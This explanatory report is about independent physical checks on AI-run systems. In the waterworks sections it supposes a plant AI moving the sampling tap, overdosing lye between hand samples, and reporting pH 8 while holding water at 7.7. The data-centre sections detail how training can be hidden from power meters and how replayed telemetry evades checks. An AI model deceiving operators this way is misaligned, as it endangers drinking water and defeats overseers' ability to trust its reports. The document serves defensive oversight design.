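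If the AI revised the sampling procedure so that staff drew from a tap upstream of the lye pump, every hand reading would look safe. The owner can prevent this by engraving the tap's label and fixing the thresholds to the wall beside it, on a card that only two named people can replace. Staff will still tend to follow the newest message on their phones, so they need to know that the card takes priority.

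The operator may consult the AI about a discrepancy only after taking the second measurement and writing the result in the logbook, so that the AI can't explain the discrepancy away. With 16 comparisons a day, instruments that are working properly would cause a false alarm about every 23 days. If alarms become much more frequent, the town engineer should investigate before staff learn to dismiss them. An AI that could cause harmless discrepancies might still wear down the staff's patience.

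Operators can roll dice to choose when to take the next sample, but an AI with access to door logs or security cameras could see them walk to the tap. It could also raise the lye dose between samples. Half an hour at triple the normal dose would add only 12.5 per cent to a shift's lye use, which is below the threshold for the tank. A paper chart recorder on the separate pH probes would show the episode even if nobody was there. The recorder would not help against an AI that kept every value slightly inside its limit.

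Such small errors can do harm over a long time. If the AI reported pH 8 but held the water at 7.7 to save lye, the hand readings would stay within the threshold. Over months, the water might dissolve more lead from old pipes. Staff could notice in the paper book that the hand readings were consistently lower than the AI's. An outside laboratory could also test water from people's homes and send the results directly to the town engineer, but it would find the lead only after people had been drinking it.

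### Cameras and robots as gauge readers

A camera aimed at a dial can photograph it every minute, more often than any operator could read it. At that rate, it would have photographed the 15-minute overspeed at Natanz about 15 times. The pictures should go over their own link to a separate computer or person, and be stored where the plant's AI cannot edit them.

Someone who controlled the link could replay old pictures. A cheap defence is to put a small board beside the gauge. At the start of each shift, an operator rolls dice, writes the number on the board and records it in the paper book. A picture that shows an earlier shift's number is a replay. This does not stop someone from editing the pointer in a live picture, so a person should still read the dial now and then.

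Companies sell walking robots that read dials on inspection rounds. One robot can cover a large site with a single camera, but whoever plans its route decides which gauges go unread. A robot with an arm brings a larger risk, because an AI that commands it could turn manual valves and calibration screws that the AI otherwise could not touch. For a few critical gauges, a fixed camera is safer.

### Checking a data centre by its power use

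The owner of a data centre may have a reason to falsify its readings. Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to get this evidence, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. One uses separate analog sensors, such as power meters, so that inspectors do not have to trust the chips.

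The aim is to account for nearly all the computing a site has done. Inspectors count the hours that chips were active and calculate how many of them the declared work explains:

hours explained = declared operations/(peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that useful work achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, a total of 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can do 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the owner declares 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared work accounts for all 10 million chip-hours. At 50 per cent, it accounts for only 8 million, leaving a fifth of the chip-hours unexplained. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the utilisation estimate.

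Inspectors could estimate the number of operations from the energy used, but the number of operations a chip performs per joule varies with the task, temperature and clock speed. They could also check whether the pattern of power use matches the declared work.

Meters also miss electricity that does not pass through them. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the power readings with signs such as heat. Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the heat that cooling water carries away is

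P = ṁcΔT

where ṁ is the mass of water per second, c its heat capacity and ΔT its rise in temperature. Suppose a site declares 50 megawatts, the power meters are accurate to 0.5 per cent and the heat measurement to 2 per cent. The discrepancy threshold is then about 3 megawatts. A hidden supply of 5 megawatts would stand out, but one of 2 megawatts, enough for over a thousand high-end chips, probably would not.

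### Telling training from other work

When thousands of chips train a model together, about once a second they compute at high power, then pause briefly to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to test whether a meter on the whole facility could pick up this rhythm. Their method follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, if the owner did not try to hide them.

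The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because the high and low phases largely cancel out when averaged over a full second. An ordinary billing meter would not work because it records totals over many minutes.

Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, 13 per cent of the disguised runs escaped detection, because some rhythms were much easier to hide than others. If each of the day's 288 periods had given an independent 27 per cent chance of detection, almost every run would have been caught. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

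A battery or similar store between the chips and the meter might disguise the chips' power use better, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test one. Suppose a 100-megawatt load drops by 30 per cent for a third of each second. Smoothing it would take only about 7 megajoules (2 kilowatt-hours) of storage, but the equipment would have to absorb 20 megawatts for a third of every second and would wear out. Inspectors could put their meters between the store and the chips, but they would need many more meters.

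Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) provide better evidence from real hardware in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. A classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the step that updates the model draws noticeably less power.

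They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but detected the fourth, which mixed small updates with ordinary use, 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule for the dip in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

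*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) takes a cheaper approach, using the chip's own reports of its activity. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner controls the software that reads those reports and could replay old ones while a hidden job runs. An external probe avoids this weakness.

Even a perfect power reading reveals little about the purpose of the work. A model may draw much the same power whether it is writing a poem or malicious code. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other repetitive jobs, such as processing a large batch of questions, can look like training. Inspectors can use a power reading as a reason to ask what a site was doing, but they need other evidence to check the answer.

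### What has been tried

Each part of the waterworks design is ordinary engineering, but there appears to be no public trial of the whole design at a plant run by AI. West Yost's *Consequence Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering (CCE) for the Water Sector* describes the consultancy's work with Idaho National Laboratory to adapt CCE to waterworks, including hardwired switches that let people run equipment without automation. An Idaho National Laboratory feature describes efforts to interest the consultants who design Idaho's water systems. Neither reports how well the designs withstand an attack.

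| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Pump limits, flow interlocks and day tanks | In MassDEP's permit checklist by 2009 |
| Automatic pH shutdown | In use, but the probe failed at Oxford in 2021 |
| Protection against an AI's indirect influence | No public trial found |
| Current probe on an AI chip | Tested on one real chip by Gargiulo and Kulp |
| Power meter for a whole data centre | Simulated by Kimpson and colleagues, with a hardware test planned |
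| Full accounting of a site's computing | Proposed by Baker and colleagues, with major parts unbuilt or untested |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the IAEA's tamper-evident seals on nuclear material as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Similar seals could protect a power meter. The owner would also need assurance that the meter was not being used to spy, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet the design and take apart a random sample of meters.

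### Limits of speed, skill and scale

Some work cannot be checked by measuring a physical quantity. If an AI approves loans or writes software, a thermometer on its computer cannot show whether the loans are sound or the program is safe. Independent evidence can still exist, but it has to come from another party's records. An auditor, for example, can compare a company's accounts with statements obtained directly from its bank. Those records may also pass through an AI.

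Other processes are unstable without constant computer control. If a small error doubles every half second, it grows a hundredfold in about 3.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to read a gauge and respond. A separate, simpler controller could take over. A trip could instead shut the process down if stopping is safe, but an aircraft that needs computers to stay stable cannot switch them off in flight.

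CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so people also need practice to keep them. At the example waterworks, operators could set the doses themselves for one shift a week. With five operators, each would practise about ten times a year, compared with two or three times if they did this for one shift a month. Dosing would be less precise during the manual shifts.

Staffing costs grow with every site. Eight rounds a day at ten minutes each take about 490 hours a year, over a quarter of a full-time job. A company with 50 such works would need about 13 more full-time staff, before counting travel between unattended sites. Federal rules already make some allowance for size by letting unfiltered systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer replace continuous chlorine monitoring with one to four hand samples a day.

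Baker and colleagues estimate that accurately accounting for the computing done in data centres might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

Physical limits are much easier to use at many sites than hand readings. A smaller pump and a flow switch are bought once and need only periodic tests, so a company with 50 works could fit them everywhere. It could limit frequent hand sampling to works where the first house is close or the town has little water in reserve.
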